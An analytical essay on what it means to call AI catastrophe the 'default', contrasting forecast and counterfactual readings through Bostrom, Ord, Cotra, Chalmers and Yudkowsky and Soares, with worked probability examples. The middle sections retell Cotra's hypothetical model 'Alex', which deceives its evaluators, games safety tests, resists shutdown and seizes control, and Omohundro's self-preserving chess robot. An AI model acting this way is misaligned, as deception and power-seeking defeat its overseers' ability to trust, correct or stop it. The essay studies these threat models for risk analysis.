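# What It Means to Call AI Catastrophe the Default: Forecast and Counterfactual Readings

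## The claim and the two ways to hear it

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence describe catastrophe as the "default" outcome of building very advanced systems. Some are predicting that things will go badly. Others mean that things would go badly without certain precautions, which they may fully expect people to take. Readers often cannot tell from the word alone how likely the writer thinks catastrophe is.

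The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea as a question in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book whose eighth chapter has the title "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom's answer is more guarded than the title. One can begin to see, Bostrom writes, "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating machine superintelligence, and a page later he allows that the reasoning has loose ends. Commentators have mostly kept just one of these hedges. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes the words "a plausible default outcome" and argues against them. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's premises and conclusions, also keeps "plausible" and puts "default" in italics. (Whether a plausible default has to be more likely than not is a separate question.)

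Eleven years after Bostrom's book, Barnett and Scher (2025) left out "plausible" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, writing of humanity losing control to AI, "We see this as the *default* outcome of near-term ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI development. They also believe that the "default trajectory" of AI has a high likelihood of catastrophe, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper describes the default outcome as "likely catastrophe and human extinction".

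### The terms, and why anyone expects danger

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem* defines it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to pursue the aims its developers intended. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world, whether or not people survive.

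Existential catastrophe is a broader idea, and AI is only one possible cause of it. Bostrom includes both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Agar tells readers to take the phrase to mean human extinction, which excludes the case where people survive but have no say over what happens to them. "AI catastrophe" can cover both advanced AI killing most people and advanced AI permanently taking control of the future from humanity.

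Betz reconstructs the core of Bostrom's argument as three premises. First, a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control. Second, its intelligence would not determine its goals, so its only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Third, almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, so even the pi calculator would have a use for the matter and energy that people need to live. Bostrom thinks it is technically much easier to build a system with a goal like that than one that values human welfare, so the first superintelligence may have such a goal "absent a special effort". MIRI adds that developers currently grow neural networks through training instead of designing them part by part, and have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a network or to check that it is there.

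### A car on a bend

The two readings differ on the phrase "absent a special effort". On the forecast reading, a person who calls catastrophe the default predicts that it will happen, taking into account everything people will do in response. On the counterfactual reading, the person claims that catastrophe would happen if people did not take certain countermeasures, such as safety research, company precautions, laws or a halt to development.

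If nobody steers a car approaching a bend, the car leaves the road. That is true of nearly every car and bend, so a driving instructor could reasonably call ending up in the ditch the default. But the passengers don't expect a crash, because the driver is awake, can see the bend and will almost certainly steer. Calling the ditch the default is therefore true as a counterfactual claim but false as a forecast.

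The forecast can also be true when the counterfactual claim is false. On a straight road, a driver who panics and jerks the wheel may put the car in a ditch it would have missed with nobody steering. On sheet ice, both claims may be true, since the car slides off the road whatever the driver does.

A car approaching a bend will leave the road if nobody steers, but we expect the driver to steer because we have seen drivers get round thousands of bends. We have no such record for superintelligence. People who agree that AI would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened can still disagree about whether the people in a position to act have recognized the danger, or whether their actions would have any effect.

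Agar grants that nobody has solved what Bostrom calls the control problem, the problem of controlling what a superintelligence would do. But he thinks we should expect to solve some unsolved problems. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on a charge. Even if nobody at the start of 2016 could build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres, designers knew roughly how to make one, by continuing the kind of work they were already doing. Bringing a live Tyrannosaurus back from the Cretaceous is a different sort of problem, because no existing line of work leads towards it. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem. He expects progress in AI itself to supply the solution and concludes that there is no need to delay.

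That comparison holds to the extent that people can improve control the way they improve batteries, through trial and error. Agar thinks they can, because he expects AI systems to gradually gain the ability to form plans and act on them. MIRI thinks that many of the problems that matter won't show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try. Agar and MIRI could agree that catastrophe would follow if control didn't improve and still disagree about whether people can improve it in time.

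Some writers say which reading they intend. In the blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". The parenthesis makes this a counterfactual claim. MIRI also states a condition in its essay, where it describes extinction as the default outcome "if governments do not intervene" to halt development.

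The sentence from Barnett and Scher is harder to classify. It is conditional on superintelligence arriving soon, but it names no countermeasure. They compare four possible futures and rate the risk of losing control as high if the United States races ahead with a national project or if governments keep regulating lightly, the course they mark as the default. They rate it as middling if rival countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low if the world builds the means to halt AI development and uses them. So they think the outcome depends heavily on what people choose. Whether they also forecast catastrophe depends on how likely they think a halt is, and the word "default" doesn't show that.

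### Default as a presumption

"Default" can also mean the answer people assume until someone refutes it, as a court presumes innocence. This sense is easy to mistake for a forecast.

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco (2023) divides risky undertakings into two kinds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) In a "default-success" scenario, such as modern aviation, accidents are rare and usually require several independent failures at once. In a "default-failure" scenario, accidents are the norm. For example, when a programmer writes an unfamiliar kind of program, it crashes, and fixing the first bug doesn't help because the second is enough to crash it. Langosco expects default failure when people attempt something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they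 have built, and says in a footnote that AGI meets both conditions.

Langosco uses the distinction to assess an argument between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice has a high P(doom), meaning she thinks AI catastrophe is likely. Bob calls her overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technology, and says she should lower her estimate to reflect that uncertainty. Langosco has seen real people have this argument with estimates of 0.5% against roughly 10%, and 10% against 90%. He answers Bob that uncertainty is reassuring only when success is the normal outcome. For example, nobody should be reassured when a company's security engineers don't understand the system they are supposed to protect. He thinks Bob should instead offer concrete reasons for hope, such as that countries could agree not to build AGI for 40 years while researchers solve alignment.

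That last step puts the burden of proof on Bob. One reader objected in the comments that *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* needs a model of what AGI will be like before it can conclude that failure is the default, and that this model is what sceptics dispute. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, and Langosco agreed that the post alone should not persuade a sceptic.

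Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, started the same dispute over the burden of proof on another forum by contrasting "default doom" with "default we're fine" and asking people with low estimates what they expected to go right. Joshua Blake replied that the question already leaned towards doom, even though most arguments for doom need quite a few hypotheses to be true together. Blake started from the view that most specific hypotheses are wrong, including the one that AI will relentlessly optimise for some goal. Colbourn instead treated the absence of such optimisers as the specific hypothesis that needed a reason.

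A trace of this appears in how MIRI's supporters talk. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter argued that nobody can model the period between today's AI and superintelligence with much confidence, and linked MIRI's talk of "default outcomes" to a similar intuition. On this view, detailed stories of rescue deserve little trust. Another commenter didn't accept doom as the default frame.

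A presumption is a rule about who has to argue first. It isn't a forecast, because it has no probability attached, or a counterfactual claim, because it doesn't specify any countermeasures to leave out.

### Probabilities, with and without conditions

When people put a probability on AI catastrophe, they are reporting how strongly they expect it to happen, since nobody can rerun history and count how often it does. Someone at 90% should think it about fair to risk $9 to win $1 by betting on catastrophe. Langosco points out that 90% is less dogmatic than it sounds, because people with well-calibrated beliefs often change their minds about claims they hold at 90%.

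Langosco also sketches how a person might get to such a number. Nearly every scenario this person can imagine ends in extinction, so within their own model of the future the probability is 99%. But the model is surely wrong somewhere. Governments might regulate enough to delay AGI by ten years, or researchers might learn to see inside AI systems faster than expected. No single story of this kind is likely, but together they might be worth ten percent or so, and the person settles on 90%. That final figure is an all-things-considered probability: it takes in everything the person expects people to do about the danger. (Langosco offers the numbers as an illustration and does not personally go above 90%.)

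A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another is the case. The notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Take the bend again, with invented numbers. Of 10,000 drivers who reach it, 10 have fallen asleep and don't steer, and 9 of those 10 leave the road. Of the 9,990 who do steer, 1 leaves the road. The probability of leaving the road given no steering is 9/10,000 divided by 10/10,000, which is 0.9. The probability of leaving the road, with nothing supposed about steering, is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. Both figures describe the same bend and the same drivers, and one is 900 times the other. (Sleeping drivers may also have been going too fast, so 0.9 need not be what would happen if somebody held an ordinary driver's wheel still; that is an interventional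 probability.)

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. This estimate is conditional, so the overall probability also depends on how likely such a response is and how much it would reduce the risk. Someone who thought the response would almost certainly happen and succeed could accept MIRI's estimate and still expect humanity to survive.

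## The forecast reading: what will happen, responses included

On the forecast reading, calling catastrophe the default is a claim about how likely it is, all things considered. To estimate that probability, a forecaster has to predict what people will do as well as what AI systems will do. This includes how much safety research will get done and whether it will work, which laws will pass and whether companies will obey them, and what the public will demand after a frightening accident. The forecaster also has to account for responses that make things worse and, if the forecast is published, for what readers do about it.

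Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the major powers sign a treaty limiting AI. They put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if the treaty exists and 30% if it doesn't. (All of these numbers are invented.) Their forecast is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

If the powers sign the treaty, the forecast of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 5%, because it already included most of the treaty's benefit. If the talks collapse, the forecast rises to 30%. A forecaster whose estimate barely changes after governments act may have expected them to act.

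### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord gives estimates of this kind for a range of dangers. Each is the probability of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord counts extinction, collapse with no recovery, and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. He puts the total risk at about 1 in 6. Unaligned AI is the largest part, at about 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics are the next largest among the named technologies, at 1 in 30. He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

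Ord writes that these estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the total risk under business as usual at about 1 in 3, twice his forecast. He compared it to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks we will probably take one out before pulling the trigger, and could take out both if we tried hard enough. He gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI, so doubling his 1 in 10 forecast to get one would be a guess.

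Ord did split the AI figure another way. He thought there was about a 50% chance of humanity creating something more intelligent than itself this century, and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if it did. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 20% is conditional on the technology arriving, but it still accounts for the precautions Ord expects people to take. A reader who keeps the 20% but now considers such AI nearly certain this century would forecast about a 1 in 5 chance of losing control.

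Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he expected people to respond because the signs would become impossible to ignore as AI and biotechnology matured, and near misses would alert people to the danger. He also thought the arguments were strong enough to persuade almost anyone if their supporters made them less "mathsy". His halving of the risk depends on this prediction about human behaviour, which is separate from any view about how AI works.

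Events have since tested parts of it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled having written that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. During Covid, people united for a few months before splitting along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity experts had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, but even the burst didn't come. On AI, however, governments made a lot of progress in 16 months. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the United States and Britain each set up a safety institute. The record on whether a scare produces a response is therefore mixed, and a forecaster who assumes it will should probably be less sure than Ord was in 2020.

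In the same talk, Ord uses climate change to illustrate two ways a risk can fall, which he calls causal and evidential. The causal reduction happened because countries emitted less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Climate scientists also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to one of 2.5–4°C. This reduction was evidential, because it made extreme warming seem less likely by showing that the danger had been smaller all along.

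A forecast of catastrophe can fall because the danger is smaller than people feared or because people are acting to reduce it. Only the first reason also lowers the estimated risk if nobody acts. For example, learning that the planet is less sensitive to carbon would lower the estimated harm from climate change even without any cuts in emissions, while making the cuts would leave that no-action estimate unchanged. Someone who sees only that a forecast has dropped from 20% to 10% can't tell which of these happened.

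Most of the AI news Ord considered was about things people did, though he did not sort it this way. He thought it was bad that companies had begun racing each other and good that governments had started paying attention. The shift from game-playing systems to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, looks more like a discovery about what powerful AI would be like, and he judged its effects mixed. He saw no clear direction overall and left his estimate of 1 in 10 roughly unchanged.

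Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even that was surprisingly precise for such a subject. Ord's "unaligned AI" plainly includes a system that seizes power for its own ends, but Aird couldn't tell whether it also includes one that faithfully serves a would-be dictator, or one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to help. If Ord left those out, his forecast for AI as a whole should be higher than 1 in 10. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues instead that neither AI nor engineered pandemics pose nearly as high a risk as Ord contends.

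### A ban inside the estimate

Ord includes the world's response in a single overall judgement. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give one response its own probability. They describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop anyone from building extremely powerful systems (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If powerful systems are built, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

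Catastrophe requires all four to fail. They estimate the probability that each one fails given that the previous ones have failed, then multiply these probabilities. Their definition of "doom" includes any of the following within a few thousand years: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so their "doom" is narrower than AI catastrophe in the broad sense.

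They calculate the sum for several imaginary people. The last column below is a new calculation from their inputs, with the chance of a ban set to zero and the other three chances unchanged.

| Imaginary forecaster | Chance of a ban, if science doesn't stop AI first | P(doom) | P(doom) with no chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
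| "Alignment fan" | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The "cultural plateau fan" puts the chance of doom at 47.9%, slightly below even, but only because they give a 30% chance to a ban. Without the ban, they would expect doom by about two to one. The 47.9% therefore depends on a prediction about politics as well as about AI.

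Cappelen and colleagues think a real forecast should put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance as high as 80% still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of catastrophe under 5%, they must also give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of working in that case.

A ban faces two obstacles. The world doesn't agree that AI threatens its existence, and even a country that did agree would have reason to keep building while its rivals do. Cappelen and colleagues see accidents as one way to overcome both, since a disaster could convince people of the danger and show them what to prohibit. Small accidents are likely, but they probably wouldn't be enough, and accidents large enough to force a ban are less likely. The precedents are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but carmakers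 keep making bigger cars even though cars kill over a million people a year. None of the bans or retreats that followed past accidents has lasted close to a thousand years.

One of their scenarios shows why a forecaster can't assume that each precaution lowers the risk independently of the others. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Without that disaster, which might have led to a ban, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. It is hard to say whether this would happen often enough to matter, and they admit that the harm is difficult to estimate, but a forecast still has to allow for it.

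### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can prompt a response. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that causes its own failure a suicidal prophecy; it is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. A self-fulfilling prophecy causes itself to come true, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money and so make it fail.

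Some warnings about AI are meant to help prevent the outcomes they describe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways AI could kill all or almost all humans. They don't present any of these futures as inevitable, and they say they hope to build support for preventing them.

Someone who publishes a probability has a harder task, because the number is supposed to be right and publishing it may change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that forecasters can allow for the effect of a public forecast, and Herbert Simon reached the same result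 for election forecasts that year.

Suppose that announcing a probability p of catastrophe makes the true probability

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

People do more about a danger when the forecast is more alarming. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the actual risk 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.6 frightens people into cutting the risk to 0.3, half the announced figure. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 0.3, people relax and the risk rises to 0.45. A forecast that is still right after everyone has heard it must satisfy p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4.

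Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. R can be plotted in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every case where the two are equal. The line for R runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the line must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. There may be more than one, but Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that there is exactly one if a change in the announcement always moves the risk by at most a fixed fraction, smaller than one, of that change. In the example the fraction is one half.

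Political responses to a forecast may well jump at a threshold. Imagine that governments halt AI development if the announced risk is 0.5 or more, and otherwise do nothing, and that the risk is 0.1 with a halt and 0.6 without. Announcing a risk below 0.5 then leads to a risk of 0.6, and announcing 0.5 or more leads to 0.1, so no announced number matches the resulting risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing announcements partly at random, but the method learns from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, and human extinction can happen only once. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a different limit. Even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

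Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this requires knowing how people will react and how far they will believe the forecast. If the public in the example took the announcement half as seriously, the risk would be 0.6 − 0.25p and the forecast that comes true would be 0.48. The reaction to a single philosopher's estimate is probably so small that the public and private forecasts nearly coincide. An announcement by several governments at once could cause a large enough reaction to make them differ. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it is difficult to make estimates that allow for whether people will take your advice.

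The accurate announcement also does less good than an exaggerated one would. Announcing 0.4 leaves a 0.4 chance of catastrophe, while announcing certain catastrophe would cut it to 0.1, as long as people believed it. Perdomo makes the general point that a forecast can match events perfectly and still leave people in a poor situation that a different forecast would have improved. This gives anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe a motive to exaggerate, and readers who suspect exaggeration will discount what they hear. In the same example, reassuring people that the risk is only 0.1 raises it to 0.55.

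### Predicting our own choices

People who want to act on the forecast of AI catastrophe object that it seems useless for deciding what to do if it depends on what we decide. A driver coming up to a bend, for example, steers without working out how likely they are to steer.

Some philosophers hold a strict version of this view, that people who are deliberating about what to do can't rationally assign probabilities to their own options. One argument is that bets can't measure these probabilities. If someone is offered a large enough prize for correctly predicting whether they will order red wine tonight, they will bet on red and then order it, so their willingness to bet reflects how much they want the prize and like red wine. Isaac Levi defends the view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Hájek rejects it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, arguing that people can rationally have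 such probabilities while they deliberate and that the probabilities have many theoretical uses.

The practical objection mostly fails whoever is right about that, because humanity's response comes from many people and institutions deciding separately. A safety researcher, a voter, a company or a small country doesn't choose what legislatures will do, and each has to predict the others to choose well. A researcher who expects governments to ban dangerous AI anyway might reasonably work on pandemics instead, while one who expects governments to do nothing might campaign for the ban.

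The objection does hold for anyone who controls a large part of the response. In the treaty example, suppose one government's signature decides whether the treaty comes into force. The 10% forecast assumes that this government will probably sign, so it would be absurd for the government to treat the forecast as a reason not to. It needs to know how much difference signing would make. Ord partly concedes this in the interview, where he suggests that the headline figure should perhaps be 1 in 3, the difference in risk between carrying on as usual and responding well.

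## The counterfactual reading: what would happen without countermeasures

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI needs a counterfactual claim about what would happen if it didn't sign. A complete claim of this kind includes an outcome, the countermeasures that the speaker assumes nobody takes, and the probability of the outcome under that assumption. An example is "If no country signs the treaty, there is a 30% chance that AI kills most people." The claim "AI will kill us by default" omits the countermeasures and the probability.

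Suppose a hydrologist calculates that the worst flood in a century would put three metres of water in a riverside town if it had no levee. The town is about to build one, so the hydrologist isn't predicting that the water will get that deep. The builders can use the figure to decide how high to make the levee, and to see that one metre would be too low.

Claims about AI without countermeasures likewise describe the problem that the countermeasures have to solve. Karnofsky makes such a claim in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* and treats it as a starting point for working out what an effective countermeasure would need to do. He also supposes that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's, which he compares to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

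### Cotra's three assumptions

Ajeya Cotra works through one such claim at length in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She was then working under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could set off an explosion of scientific and technological progress. She thinks the most straightforward way to build it is a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Developers train one large neural network on tasks ranging from programming to writing novels, and reward whatever gets high scores from human evaluators and automatic scoring.

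Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is "more likely than not" if three assumptions all hold:

- **Racing forward:** companies push to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- **The method scales far:** larger networks and harder tasks are enough, with no new training strategy, to produce models that can do frontier research on their own and then go further.
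- **Naive safety effort:** companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

She doesn't defend the assumption about scaling, but finds it plausible enough to examine. She makes the other two "not because I believe they are true" but because they help people discuss how to lower the risk. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of a takeover soon turn to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether they would build such dangerous systems at all. She wanted to set those questions aside and work out what would happen if people did little.

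The racing and naive safety assumptions concern what people do, while the scaling assumption concerns how the technology works. Cotra's claim could therefore be correct even if a takeover never happens, because people might take more care than assumed or the method might stop working. For example, the models might need to be too large for anyone to afford, or developers might run out of hard enough tasks.

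### From training to takeover

Cotra makes her argument through a story about a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk. It rewards Alex for solving maths problems, winning games, writing software that runs well and giving business advice that evaluators find promising. By the end of training, Alex can make long, inventive plans in new situations, because Magma has been trying to produce that ability.

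Training also gives Alex a detailed picture of its own situation. Much of its reward comes from human evaluators, and Magma wants it to do machine-learning research, so it has to learn how people train models like itself. Cotra expects Alex to know its evaluators' biases at least as well as an English student knows which political views please the professor.

Because of those biases, lying can earn more reward than telling the truth. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would probably have earned more reward by denying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra would be very surprised if Magma's engineers made no comparable errors. Alex would therefore earn the most reward by looking as good as possible to its evaluators, which means deceiving them wherever they are wrong. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

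Magma notices bad behaviour and trains against it. It can hire more thoughtful evaluators, make Alex explain its choices, and stage situations that tempt Alex to lie, then penalize the lies. Cotra expects these measures to fix the problems Magma can see, and Alex eventually to pass every safety test the company can devise. But the measures only change which deceptions get rewarded. More thoughtful evaluators still have some blind spots, and Alex can learn to exploit those instead. Even if Magma removed every case in which Alex could gain by deceiving someone, honesty would only get as much reward as playing the training game.

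In the lab this does limited harm. Magma then releases perhaps millions of copies of Alex to do research, including research on better chips and better versions of Alex. The work soon becomes too fast and unfamiliar for staff to follow, and they can reward Alex only for crude results such as higher profits. Once the copies can overpower people, seizing control serves almost any goal Alex might have. If the goal is reward, Alex can take over the computers that record it. If training has left Alex with other goals, it can pursue them without people modifying it or shutting it down. If an early attempt fails, Magma penalizes it, which probably trains Alex to wait for a better chance.

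None of this requires Alex to want things as people do. Karnofsky, who retells the argument for general readers, uses the word "aim" and gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it picks the moves that best fit a plan for reaching it.

The step most open to dispute is that training settles on deception. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple or natural strategy for a network to learn, so training might keep it even if it earns somewhat less reward. She thinks this is a fragile assumption to rely on, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward.

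Karnofsky considers the harder case where deception is rewarded so rarely that a simple rule of telling the truth would do almost as well. He answers that "tell the truth" isn't a simple rule when a question involves value judgements, and that people who depend on a supervisor's ratings do learn how the supervisor judges them. These are reasons to expect deception, but they are far from proof. Karnofsky is even less sure of the last step, from an unintended aim to an attempt to control the world. A system that aims only to sit in a chair for five minutes has no reason to seek that control. But he doubts that such modest aims would survive in systems whose developers keep pushing them to do more ambitious things.

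Cotra isn't confident of her claim either. "More likely than not" is her judgement of how well the steps hold together, not the result of a calculation. She also made the story simpler and faster than the future she thought most likely, in which many specialized models improve over years of use. She says outright that she isn't calling a takeover extremely difficult to avoid.

Cotra's story shows where a countermeasure would have to act. Magma rewards Alex for its behaviour and results, so one option is to give feedback on the computation inside the network too. Hiring better evaluators would not be enough, but it might work to give evaluators so much help from AI that Alex can't find ways to deceive them. In 2022, Cotra saw no strong evidence that anyone could do this.

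### Drives, defeaters and countermeasures

Other writers had used similar formulas before Cotra. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will develop what he called basic drives, and that some of these are dangerous (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers whether machines will go on to design ever more intelligent machines, and concludes that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters".

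| | Outcome | What the claim supposes absent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | AI systems resist shutdown, copy themselves and take resources | Very careful design | No figure |
| Chalmers | Superintelligence arrives, roughly within centuries | Disasters, disinclination and active prevention | No figure |
| Cotra | AI takeover | A pause in time, and all but the obvious steps against takeover | More likely than not |
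| Karnofsky | AI systems defeat humanity, by killing or containing people | Any specific attempt to prevent the problem | More than 50% |

Omohundro imagines a robot that plays chess. He argues that it will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more games, and that it will try to steal resources that would help it play. Unless its builders are very careful, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

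Omohundro describes tendencies that powerful AI systems would have even while something counteracted them. He could be right about every such system even if none ever did any harm, so his claim doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. He does think one kind of countermeasure, blocking a system's access to its own code, won't stop it from improving itself, because an intelligent system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve. He hopes instead that people can build human values into such systems.

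Chalmers allows for more exceptions. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational, as when people lose interest in building such machines or governments ban them. Others are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. "Absent defeaters" therefore excludes misfortunes as well as deliberate countermeasures. An AI disaster could itself be a defeater if it stopped technological progress before superintelligence arrived. Chalmers predicts only that superintelligence will arrive, and he doesn't try to settle whether that would be good or bad.

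He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because saying that a singularity will happen absent defeaters would then mean little more than that it will happen unless it doesn't. People who say that AI will cause a catastrophe "without adequate safety measures" can make the same mistake. If "adequate" means "enough to prevent a catastrophe", the claim is true by definition and gives no information about how dangerous AI is. To avoid this, a speaker has to be able to say which measures are missing without mentioning whether they would work.

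Karnofsky supposes that developers make no specific attempt to prevent the problems he describes. A footnote defines "likely" as "more than 50/50", although people don't always use "default" to mean a probability that high. The figure applies only under his assumptions. He had seen estimates of the overall risk from about 1% to about 99%, and he wasn't trying to give his own.

### The "if" in the title

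The title of the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about artificial superintelligence. The full thesis, which the national-security site Lawfare quotes in a review, adds two conditions, that the builders are using "anything remotely like current techniques" and that they are relying on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Soares gave the same two conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking when asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all.

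These conditions assume that superintelligence is built, and that nobody has learned to build it very differently, but they allow for ordinary safety work. Even if a company tried far harder than Magma, with more tests and better evaluators, Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die as long as its techniques were recognizably today's. Their claim is therefore much stronger than Cotra's, which no longer applies once companies go beyond the obvious precautions.

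*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives the thesis as "if anyone builds AI, everyone everywhere, will die". This leaves out the condition about techniques, which matters to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, because there would be no point in looking for a safer way to build superintelligence if any superintelligence meant death. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they concede that a regime for monitoring AI development can't last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One idea they discuss is making people smarter, which could help solve alignment.

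What counts as "current techniques" also changes over time. Bentham's Bulldog treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the standard example of today's methods, but one commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book, thought that no leading company would still be using RLHF in its old form. The newer methods are surely at least remotely like the old one. But nobody has said how different a method must be to fall outside the thesis, and each change of method makes it less clear whether the thesis still applies.

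The thesis uses the word "will" and gives no probability. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the post defending the book, distinguishes the book's claim that everyone would die from the claim that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Likewise, a doctor who tells a patient "this dose will kill you" is talking about the dose, not about how sure the patient should be. The distinction is sound, but someone deciding how much to give up for a ban still needs to know how confident to be, and can't learn that from the title.

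The title also leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to make sure that nobody does. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, they call for a long global ban on advanced AI development. They deny that the situation is hopeless. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that, in their experience, people who say humanity can't stop the race have failed to understand that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

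The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could still be right if a ban worked and nobody ever built superintelligence, just as an unsteered car would leave the road at a bend even if every driver steers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whether or not anyone ever does it. This is a stronger claim than "if A, then B" in elementary logic, which counts as true whenever A is false. By that rule, if nobody ever built superintelligence, "if anyone builds it, everyone lives forever" would be true as well.

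### Assumptions the author doesn't believe

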